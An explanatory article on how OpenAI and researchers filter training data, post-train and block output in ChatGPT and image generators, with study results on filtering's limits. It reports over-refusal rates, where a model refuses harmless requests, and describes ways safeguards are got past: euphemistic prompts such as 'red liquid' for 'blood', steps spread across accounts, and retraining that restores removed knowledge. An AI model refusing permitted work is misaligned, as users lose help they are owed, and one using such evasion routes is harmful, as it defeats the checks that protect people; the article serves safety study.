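# Data filtering, human feedback and reward steering in ChatGPT and DALL-E, and the harmful behaviour they leave

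## How chatbots and image generators are trained, and where developers can intervene

A chatbot answers written requests in ordinary language, and an image generator turns a written description into a picture. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known chatbot, and DALL-E was OpenAI's series of image generators. Both use models, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes these weights on huge collections of text and pictures. Those collections contain insults, pornography, instructions for crimes and private details about real people, and a model tuned on them can produce similar material.

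Developers try to prevent harmful behaviour in four ways. Data filtering removes whole documents or images before the model learns from them. Post-training changes how the trained model responds to requests. Steering adjusts the output while the model is generating it, and blocking stops requests or answers that still break the rules.

OpenAI released GPT-3, the text model from which ChatGPT descends, in 2020. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements of its answers, followed in early 2022, and ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI released the image generators DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023. In March 2025 it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT Images line has since replaced DALL-E. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out on 21 April 2026, version 2.5 on 8 September and version 2.6 on 4 November, when OpenAI's *Introducing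 Images 2.6* (2026) put output at 4 billion images a week. GPT-6 Astra, the first of the GPT-6 text models, came out on 3 September 2026.

### Learning to imitate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The computer adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model draws a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

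The penalty, −log p, does not depend on whether the text is true, kind or legal. A good guess at the next word lowers it whether the text is a recipe or a racist tirade. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues whatever sort of document its prompt resembles. Given the opening of a hateful forum post, it will tend to write the rest.

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 learned differently, through diffusion. The training program mixes random noise into a captioned picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the added noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it estimates, step by step, using the user's description as the caption.

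GPT-4o generates images more like a language model generates text. OpenAI (2025) describes the method as autoregressive in the system card, the report on safety tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. In an autoregressive model, each new piece of the picture depends on the text and the pieces already made. Under either method, the penalty depends on how closely the output matches the training pictures, so a model that has learned from many captioned photographs of wounds can draw wounds on request.

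### What OpenAI discloses about its data

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the fullest current account of the data used to train one of these models. It is a seven-page form of the kind that European Union law requires, and it gives sizes only in broad bands. OpenAI ticks the top band for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. A person reading five tokens a second nonstop would need over 60,000 years for the text alone, so any filtering has to be largely automatic.

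OpenAI names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and one crawler, its own GPTBot. It says the crawled material was collected from approximately March 2013 to May 2026. It lists the other sources by category, including academic and patent repositories, government sites, document-sharing services, community sites, data from unnamed third parties, and work commissioned from professionals. The training data may also include conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, depending on users' settings and opt-outs. It also includes synthetic data from earlier models, among them GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so Astra partly imitates the behaviour of its predecessors.

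The form contains little detail about harmful content. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal material "may include" keyword rules, classifiers (models that sort items into categories such as "violent" and "not violent") and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It gives no figures for how much these measures removed or how often they erred, so outsiders cannot tell how well the filtering worked.

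### One harmful request, from the data to the answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a working exploit: code that takes over a computer through a flaw in its software.

Developers can first intervene when they prepare the training data, by dropping whole documents or deleting particular details from those they keep. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that safety classifiers help to reduce harmful or sensitive content at this stage. OpenAI describes its removal of sexual images of children as "designed to prevent the model from developing capabilities" to make them. Exploits are harder to filter, because bug reports, security advisories and source code are useful to both defenders and attackers. Even deleting every published exploit would not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used only software flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge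 cutoff. During the test, Astra found and used two further flaws that were previously unknown, so no document describing them could have been filtered out.

In pretraining, the developer controls the mix of data, the size of the model and the length of the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the composition of the pretraining data among the things the company changed to improve Astra's behaviour. These controls are imprecise because, in ordinary pretraining, a model learns to write exploits from the same examples that teach it to find and fix bugs, so engineers cannot leave out only the first skill.

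The resulting base model may answer the request or continue it with three more forum questions, since web pages do both. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the first step, in which the model trains on ideal responses that people or existing models have written. For the exploit request, an ideal response might decline and offer to help patch the flaw. The developer can include any response it likes, but the examples cover a tiny part of what users will ask. How the model treats an unusual wording depends on how far it generalises from them.

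In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a signal comes from a second model that predicts human preferences. The developer chooses the signals and their relative weights. But only responses the model produces in training are rated, so if no person or machine tried a particular disguise for the exploit request, no rating bears directly on the answer to it. The update also changes how likely responses are without necessarily deleting what the model learned in pretraining.

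When a user types a request, the model's weights no longer change, but the developer can still alter the text that accompanies the request, such as standing instructions, and the systems around the model. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter boundary, which it trained in beforehand, for accounts that look risky. In higher-risk uses it also runs activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. If the classifier misses the pattern, the text is not paused. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ.

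The last check on Astra's conversations has two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a message touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, the two areas the system covers. If so, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This layer can stop an exploit that every earlier layer let through, but it is much less effective against a user who never asks for one. OpenAI's threat analysis includes people who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by reviewing whole accounts and issuing suspensions and bans.

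A request for a forbidden picture goes through a similar sequence of checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first checks the wording of the request. A monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and finally the finished picture before the user sees it. Uploads need checking because a user can supply what the training data lacked, such as a photograph of a private person for the model to edit.

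The published failure rates do not all cover the same layers. OpenAI tests its text models without the outer safeguards when measuring how they handle forbidden content, while the main safety figures in its image cards cover the model together with its checks. Readers can infer little about one kind of result from the other.

### Capability and tendency

A model that lacks a capability cannot produce a certain output however anyone asks, while a model that lacks only the tendency could produce it but rarely does. A user who asks for an exploit may be unable to tell which is true, since they get no exploit in either case.

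Astra's handling of exploits is a clear case of a model having a skill but not the tendency to use it by default. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a flaw is usable. Astra completed 2.4% of them with default access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security specialists. The gap may reflect blocks outside the model as well as the model's own refusals, so it does not isolate the effect of post-training.

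To check whether a model lacks a capability or is only refusing to use it, OpenAI tests a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the usual training to refuse. In one test, models predict how mutations change the working of a human protein, SHP2. Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, both below the 0.60 threshold that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Removing the refusals did not raise the score, which is good evidence that the model could not do the task well. On a different test, about errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48% over all the questions and 63% after an adjustment for refusals, so the raw score understated its ability.

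Data filtering aims to keep a model from acquiring a harmful capability, so that users have nothing to recover. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as developers use them against harmful output, mostly reduce the model's tendency to use a capability that remains in its weights. An adversarial prompt (a request written to get past the developer's rules) may still bring that capability out, and so may further training by anyone who has the weights. Blocking intercepts the output without changing the model's capability or tendency.

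### Precision and recall

Filters on training data and blocks on output both depend on classifiers, which can miss harmful material or flag harmless material. OpenAI's free classifier for outside developers returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories of harm, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who uses such scores must decide how high a score must be to trigger action.

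Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images contains 50 violent ones, and a classifier flags 60 images, of which 40 are violent. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Removing the flagged images would discard 20 harmless ones and leave 10 violent ones in the collection. A lower cut-off would catch more of those 10, but would usually flag more harmless images too.

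Developers often publish only precision or only recall. In a test for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the model's standard mode produced 685 images that broke the rules, and the checks on prompts and images together caught 658 of them, a recall of 96.1%. OpenAI gives no precision for that test, so readers cannot tell how many acceptable pictures the same checks would have stopped. A better classifier can improve one measure without hurting the other. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new detector of child abuse images would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would nearly double precision and keep recall about the same.

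More often, a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and how much it matters depends on how rare harmful requests are. At these rates, about 95% of Astra's refusals would be justified if half of all requests were harmful, but fewer than 2% would be if only one in a thousand were. The real share should be higher, because everyday requests are probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in a safety test. Even so, at the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, a check that wrongly blocked one image in a thousand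 would block about four million a week.

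## Removing harmful images from training data

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a post about its preparations for training, it describes removing images of graphic violence and sex from this collection. If they had stayed in, the model might occasionally have produced such images even when given an innocent prompt. The filter also changed the mix of images that remained, and much of the post is about correcting this.

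### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI first defined what counted as violent and what counted as sexual, then gathered a few hundred examples for each category, some that fitted and some that did not. *GLIDE* (2021), the paper on an earlier OpenAI image generator whose training data was filtered in the same way, says the researchers found examples of violence by searching the collection for images that matched words such as "weapon". They searched with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text.

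A classifier trained on so few examples makes many mistakes, so OpenAI improved it through active learning, in which the current classifier is used to help choose the images that people label next. To reduce false alarms, the engineers set the classifier to flag almost every harmful image, even though it then flagged many harmless ones too, and people labelled a selection of the flagged images. Because most of these were harmless, the labels gave the classifier examples of its own errors to learn from, and the labellers had to look at fewer violent and sexual pictures.

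To find harmful images that its classifier did not flag, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled images for testing. Versions that had not trained on certain harmful images tended to miss them. A program then searched the unlabelled collection for images that looked like the missed ones, and people labelled the results.

Finally, OpenAI ran the classifier over the whole collection, with a threshold set to catch more of the images that broke its rules, even if that meant removing more that did not. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

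Its recall is harder to judge. For the violence filter in *GLIDE*, the researchers chose a threshold at which the classifier missed under 1% of the harmful images, then found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. If about 1% of that batch was violent, it held about ten violent images, and a filter that misses a quarter of such images would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Even a filter that misses only 1% of violent images would leave 30,000 of them in a collection of 300 million images of which 1% are violent.

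A filter also covers only what its builders think of. The GLIDE researchers trained a hate-symbol classifier on two symbols common in America, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and expected that others remained in the data. The filtered model was also worse at drawing some harmless symbols, such as an orange triangle and the recycling sign, than a model of the same size trained on the full dataset. The researchers suspected that the unfiltered model did better because it had more training data.

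### Fewer pictures of women

To test the DALL-E 2 filter, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection. The filtered model generally produced less graphic and less explicit pictures when asked for them, though OpenAI gives no figures. It also showed more gender bias, which OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

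The filter used only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. That drop is too small to explain the pictures of chief executives by itself. If women had appeared in 30% of such pictures before filtering, the same shift would have left them in about 28%. Either the filter changed the balance more in these pictures than on average, or the model exaggerated the imbalance. *GLIDE* gives some reason to suspect the model, because the biases of the model it describes grew with guidance, a setting that makes a picture follow the prompt more closely.

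OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter removed more images of women. The internet may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifier may have been biased despite efforts to prevent it. An earlier paper, *Large image datasets* (2020), used an automatic detector of sexual content to score the classes of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It found that young women dominated the classes with the highest scores. That finding fits either reason, because the detector was also a classifier and may itself have been biased.

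Filters meant only to improve quality can have the same effect. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, studied a widely used filter that keeps the 30% of web images whose captions fit best, as measured by CLIP. Among images with a single face, software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Counts from a second labelling method imply a smaller increase, from about 26% to 39%. The filter also rejected captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity terms. Many explicit images passed both this filter and an earlier one meant to remove them.

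### Correcting the proportions

OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more in training and others for less, so that the model would learn roughly the proportions of the unfiltered collection. It could instead have checked the removed images one at a time and put the harmless ones back, but there were millions.

Let u(x) be the density of images like x in the unfiltered collection, roughly the share they make up, and let f(x) be their density in the filtered collection. If training multiplies the penalty for each image by u(x)/f(x), images like x count for f(x) × u(x)/f(x) = u(x), the same as without the filter.

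Nobody can measure these densities directly for photographs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess which of the two collections an image came from. It drew the examples from both collections in equal numbers, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(unfiltered | image) = u(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

P(filtered | image) = f(x) / (u(x) + f(x))

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels the shared denominator and leaves u(x)/f(x), the weight needed for training. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

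OpenAI illustrates the idea with cats and dogs. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs. Each animal made up half of the original collection, but cats now make up two thirds and dogs one third. The weight for a dog picture is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, and the weight for a cat picture is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. With these weights, the 25 remaining dog pictures count for 37.5 in total, as do the 50 remaining cat pictures. Each dog picture counts twice as much as a cat picture, which is why OpenAI says that multiplying the penalty for dogs by 2 fixes the imbalance.

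The method fails if the classifier is too accurate. Any single picture that survives the filter was one of 200 and is now one of 75, so its exact density ratio is 75/200, or 0.375, whether it shows a cat or a dog. Every picture then gets the same weight, which corrects nothing. The classifier has to respond to broad groups, such as dogs, without identifying which individual pictures the filter would remove. OpenAI deliberately used a simple one, a linear model on top of a small version of CLIP.

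After the correction, "woman" went from 14% less frequent than in the unfiltered collection to 1% less frequent, and "man" went from 6% less frequent to 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's sentence lists the words in one order and their old values in the reverse order. This reading matches the old values, and under either reading both words end within 1% of their unfiltered frequency.) OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias.

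The correction restores the original proportions but not the images that were removed. If the filter removed mostly photographs of women on beaches, training gives extra weight to photographs of women elsewhere. The correction aims to match the original collection, in which chief executives were already mostly men. OpenAI left that older bias outside the scope of the work.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from the training data, because earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which could expose private photographs. Among 50,000 pictures generated from training captions, reviewers had found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and every copied image had near-duplicates in the training data. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of images by almost a quarter, five times as many as the safety filter removed. Human evaluators slightly preferred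 the model trained on the smaller dataset, and a repeat of the test found no copies.

### Why DALL-E 3 kept more images

For the next model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the kinds it considered most important, such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

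With looser filters, the model also learned to draw more of what OpenAI did not want it to produce. An early version could still generate nudity and sexual content, and it sometimes made suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, from harmless prompts such as one about a person enjoying a picnic in a park. By default, the people in its pictures also tended to look white, young and female. The skew towards women was the opposite of the imbalance that filtering had caused before. The looser filters may have contributed to this change, but the training data and the handling of prompts had changed too.

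OpenAI relied on later safeguards to handle what data filtering missed: refusals by ChatGPT, checks on the prompt and the finished picture, and a method of steering image generation away from sexual content. No data filter could prevent some of the harmful images these safeguards have to catch. Testers found that they could ask for "red liquid" when the system would have rejected "blood", and removing every picture of red liquid from the training data would leave the model of little use.

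### How much filtering prevents

OpenAI's comparison of two models showed that filtering helps, but not how much. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect under controlled conditions by repeatedly training one design of image generator on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images.

The full collection held 7.94 million images, all of them made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a classifier with nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The researchers left these in for one model and took them out for another. For two more models they repeated unsafe images until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the collection. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones, and LlavaGuard classified the results. These are the shares it flagged as unsafe:

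| Unsafe images in training | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering made a difference only when someone was trying to get an unsafe picture. On harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's images were rated unsafe, which may just be LlavaGuard's error rate. On adversarial prompts, reducing the share of unsafe training images from 5% to zero cut unsafe output by about a third. The first few unsafe training images had the largest effect. Raising their share from 0% to 1.2% increased unsafe output by about 4 percentage points, compared with less than one point when the share rose from 5% to 9.6%. Developers who have already removed most unsafe images can therefore still reduce unsafe output considerably by removing the rest.

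Removing unsafe images from the training data clearly reduced unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the clean collection and five on the one with 1.2% unsafe images, and every clean model produced a lower average share of unsafe pictures (14.5% to 19.3%) than any of the others (21.6% to 22.0%). The exact spread is less certain, because the first row and first column of the published grid are identical for both groups, which looks like a copying error. The clean model was also the safest of the full-size models under three other classifiers, but the share of its pictures classified as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier.

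The share of unsafe images mattered rather than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of only a million, the rate rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A million images with 1.2% unsafe gave 21.5%, close to the result for the full collection. Because all these training runs were equally long, a higher share also meant more exposure to unsafe images. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, and its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. They ran this check only once.

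Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality in this experiment, but it removed only 1.2% of the images. The experiment also used LlavaGuard both to choose which images to remove and to judge what was unsafe afterwards. A broader filter, like the one OpenAI used for DALL-E 2, removes more useful data.

Friedrich and colleagues also describe a 17-fold amplification, because 1.2% of the training images were unsafe but 20.6% of the output was. However, the output figure comes from a test in which nine prompts out of ten are adversarial. On harmless prompts, 0.9% of the same model's output was unsafe, slightly less than the share in its training data. If one user in a hundred wrote adversarial prompts, the overall rate would be about 1.1%, and the amplification would disappear. The 17-fold figure also includes unsafe output that the model produces even when trained without unsafe images.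 Removing those images lowers the 20.6% rate by only about 4 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues cite research by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar that found a similar problem in studies of bias, where apparent amplification often came from differences between training captions and test prompts.

### Why a clean collection still gives unsafe pictures

The 16.6% rate for the model trained on no flagged images is the most important result in the experiment because it shows a limit to what filtering can do. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed many unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by excluding every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Even that drop is uncertain, because it comes from comparing single runs and the clean models already differed from one another by up to 5 points.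 The four classifiers may miss some of the same unsafe images, but missed images seem unlikely to explain most of the remaining 13.6%.

Another possibility was that pictures made by other generators contained traces of unsafe material. The researchers trained a new model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard, and its rate was higher, at 23.1%. Size does not explain this, since a clean collection of half as many generated pictures gave 15.3%. Real photographs may teach a model to draw more convincing bodies and wounds, or LlavaGuard may be more likely to flag realistic pictures.

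Part of the explanation is the image generator's text encoder, a separate model, trained earlier on other data, that turns the prompt into numbers. When the researchers replaced the usual encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to suppress unsafe meanings, the clean model's rate fell to 9.6%. The unfiltered model with SafeCLIP had a rate of 13.0%, which was still lower than the filtered model's rate with the usual encoder. *GLIDE* had reported an early sign of this. Its filtered model could not draw recognisable people, but it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery when an unfiltered CLIP model guided it.

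To explain the rest, Friedrich and colleagues propose that the model composes unsafe scenes from safe parts. It may have learned from pictures of knives in kitchens, people lying on the ground and red paint, and an adversarial prompt can ask for all of them together. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) showed that this is possible in principle. In its experiments on simple artificial images, a diffusion model produced combinations of properties that never occurred together in its training data. But Friedrich and colleagues reached their explanation mainly by ruling out alternatives, and they did not trace any unsafe picture back to the parts it came from.

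Some of the researchers' own results suggest that the classifier, LlavaGuard, may instead be flagging malformed pictures, since a badly drawn body can look like an injured one. The clean model's rate fell from about 30% a quarter of the way through training to about 16% by the end. If the unsafe pictures came from skill at combining things, the rate should have risen as the model improved. Something similar happened in another test, where overlong training damaged a model's pictures and the damage set off the classifier. Malformed pictures cannot explain the whole rate, because the finished model's pictures from harmless prompts were almost never flagged. They could still explain part of the rate on prompts that ask for bodies and violence, but people would have to look at the pictures to tell how much.

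Another experiment suggests that composition has limits. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on images that contained nothing from 11 restricted categories, including firearms, bladed weapons, copyrighted characters and famous landmarks. Across 2,695 prompts that named restricted things, the model produced them 0.11% of the time, or about three times, compared with 29.06% for a model trained on everything. Apparently a model cannot build a convincing Batman or Eiffel Tower out of other things.

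The two results are compatible because the filters removed different kinds of images. Rajan and colleagues removed every image in which they detected a gun, however harmless the scene. LlavaGuard is meant to judge whether a picture is unsafe, so a gun in an acceptable setting could stay in Friedrich and colleagues' clean collection. The classifiers that scored the output also differed, since Rajan and colleagues instructed theirs to count a picture only if it was certain. On this evidence, filtering works well against an object with a distinctive look if the developer will remove all pictures of it, but much less well against violence or humiliation, where the harm depends on how ordinary things are arranged.

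A user who retries a prompt is also more likely to get an unsafe picture than the rate per picture suggests. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their test prompts 16 times each on the clean model. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but roughly 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in 16 attempts.

### What further training does

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. To see whether the benefit of filtering lasts, Friedrich and colleagues trained all their models further on about 3,000 attractive pictures that four classifiers had all rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. Among the full-size models, it rose most in the one pretrained on the cleanest collection, from 16.6% to 25.3%. In the model pretrained on a collection that was 1.2% unsafe, it rose from 20.6% to 26.6%, so the cleanest collection's advantage shrank from 4 points to 1.3.

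The researchers think the extra training made unsafe requests easier to fulfil by making the models more capable and their pictures more realistic. Damaged pictures are a less likely cause, because a run one twentieth as long raised the clean model's rate by the same 8.7 points. Safety training in chatbots is fragile in a similar way, but here no one had trained the model to refuse anything, and better general skill was enough to weaken the protection.

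Someone who wants the missing content can also train the model on it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concluded that filtering out a concept gives limited protection when the developer keeps the weights private and none when anyone can download them. It also concluded that filtering makes the model less general.

### Keeping the harmless part of a harmful image

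Filtering out a photograph of a rifle on a beach also removes information about sand, shadows and metal. This loss is larger when the restricted categories are common. In the experiment by Rajan and colleagues, images in these categories made up about 38% of CC12M, a collection of some 12 million captioned web images. Removing them lowered the model's score on DPG-Bench, a benchmark for image generators, from 84.21 to 79.30.

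Rajan and colleagues tried to keep the useful information by giving it a separate place in the model. They split the caption of each restricted image in two, so "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". The model's attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture, have two sets of weights. One set, the shared branch, receives the caption about the dark object, and the other, the unsafe branch, receives the caption about the rifle. Each branch computes a change to the picture, and the model adds the two changes. For unrestricted images, the shared branch receives the whole caption and the unsafe branch is switched off. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch.

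A small test with handwritten digits shows what the researchers hoped for. They treated the digits 5 to 9 as unsafe and included thick strokes only among those. With the unsafe branch gone, the model could draw a thick 3, which it had never encountered, but not a 7. (This version had a third branch for the names of safe digits.)

On CC12M, the model produced restricted content for 1.63% of the prompts that asked for it and scored 82.31 on DPG-Bench. By that score, the method recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering. On PRISM-Bench, another benchmark, it recovered a little under 30%. But the model produced restricted content about 15 times as often as the filtered model (trained only on permitted images), though still far less often than the unfiltered model (trained on everything). For copyrighted characters under adversarial prompts, the rates were 3.00% for the new method, 1.09%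 for the filtered model and 14.33% for the unfiltered one.

The separation depends on the unsafe branch staying deleted. When the researchers put it back in ImageNet tests, the restricted objects returned. The developer must also choose the categories before training starts, and all 11 in the CC12M experiment were things with names. Violence may be harder to separate because the harm can lie in how objects interact, as in a picture of one person stabbing another, and the shared caption deliberately keeps interactions as part of the useful information.

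## Removing harmful text and personal data from chatbot training

A web page can mix useful and harmful material, such as a chemistry lesson, a threat and somebody's home address. A developer can filter out the whole page, or keep it and delete or mask only the address. Deleting or masking part of a document is called data redaction.

### What developers report removing

In its accounts of filtering, OpenAI mentions personal details more often than any other target. In a privacy document, OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out websites that mainly collect personal or sensitive information, along with known sources of spam, illegal content and harmful material. It then removes duplicates, which protects privacy in text as it did in DALL-E 2's training images.

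OpenAI describes its filtering more briefly in its system cards, and gives no amounts there either. For GPT-5.6, it lists personal information and harmful content, including sexual material involving minors, among what it filters. It had described the data for GPT-5 in nearly the same words a year earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cut the description to one sentence, which mentions only personal information. In its public summary of Astra's training data, OpenAI says it also filtered for websites that persistently infringe copyright.

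Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI removed duplicates and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text, and removed or masked sensitive personal details throughout the pretraining data. It plans to add filters for individual harms in future models. The company reports that safety examples made up 1.6% of one fine-tuning dataset, but it does not report how much text its filters removed.

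*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several leading developers that mention filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. None of them gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result.

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI confirmed that the labels had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text. Todor Markov and colleagues described OpenAI's moderation system in a 2022 paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They used active learning to find rare kinds of harmful text for people to label,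 as OpenAI had done with images for DALL-E 2.

### Filtering out knowledge about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published the details that companies leave out. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. As a safe substitute for truly dangerous knowledge, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as genetic changes in viruses.

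Their filter has two stages. For the first, they had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the collection without further checks.

A keyword list cannot distinguish a school lesson on pathogens from a paper on making them more infectious. In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT-Large therefore scores the flagged documents, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. The researchers trained this classifier on 198,184 documents, including expert-labelled examples of both threat-related and ordinary biology. Because it scored only the flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

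The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens included extra scientific and instructional text. For the main filtered models, the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the first 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged (8.42% of the total). In the last 50 billion, they again removed every flagged document for one model (9.36%). For another, they used the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, so they removed only 4.96%.

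Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. To better measure what the models had learned, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, after a correction for length.

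The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. The researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### What retraining can and cannot restore

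Filtering's advantage was clearest when the researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge. They trained the filtered models on another 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Even extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

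This is expected if circuit breaking hides a capability and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it. Still, 10,000 steps are not a great obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, so suitable training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If someone published a good collection of dangerous text, later attackers could reuse it, which would weaken that protection.

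Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract into the prompt. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one, because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to use a text. Many chatbots can search the web, so they may find such a text without the user's help. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the page directly, which limits how much the model adds. A company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this weakness by training a filtered model and giving only vetted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

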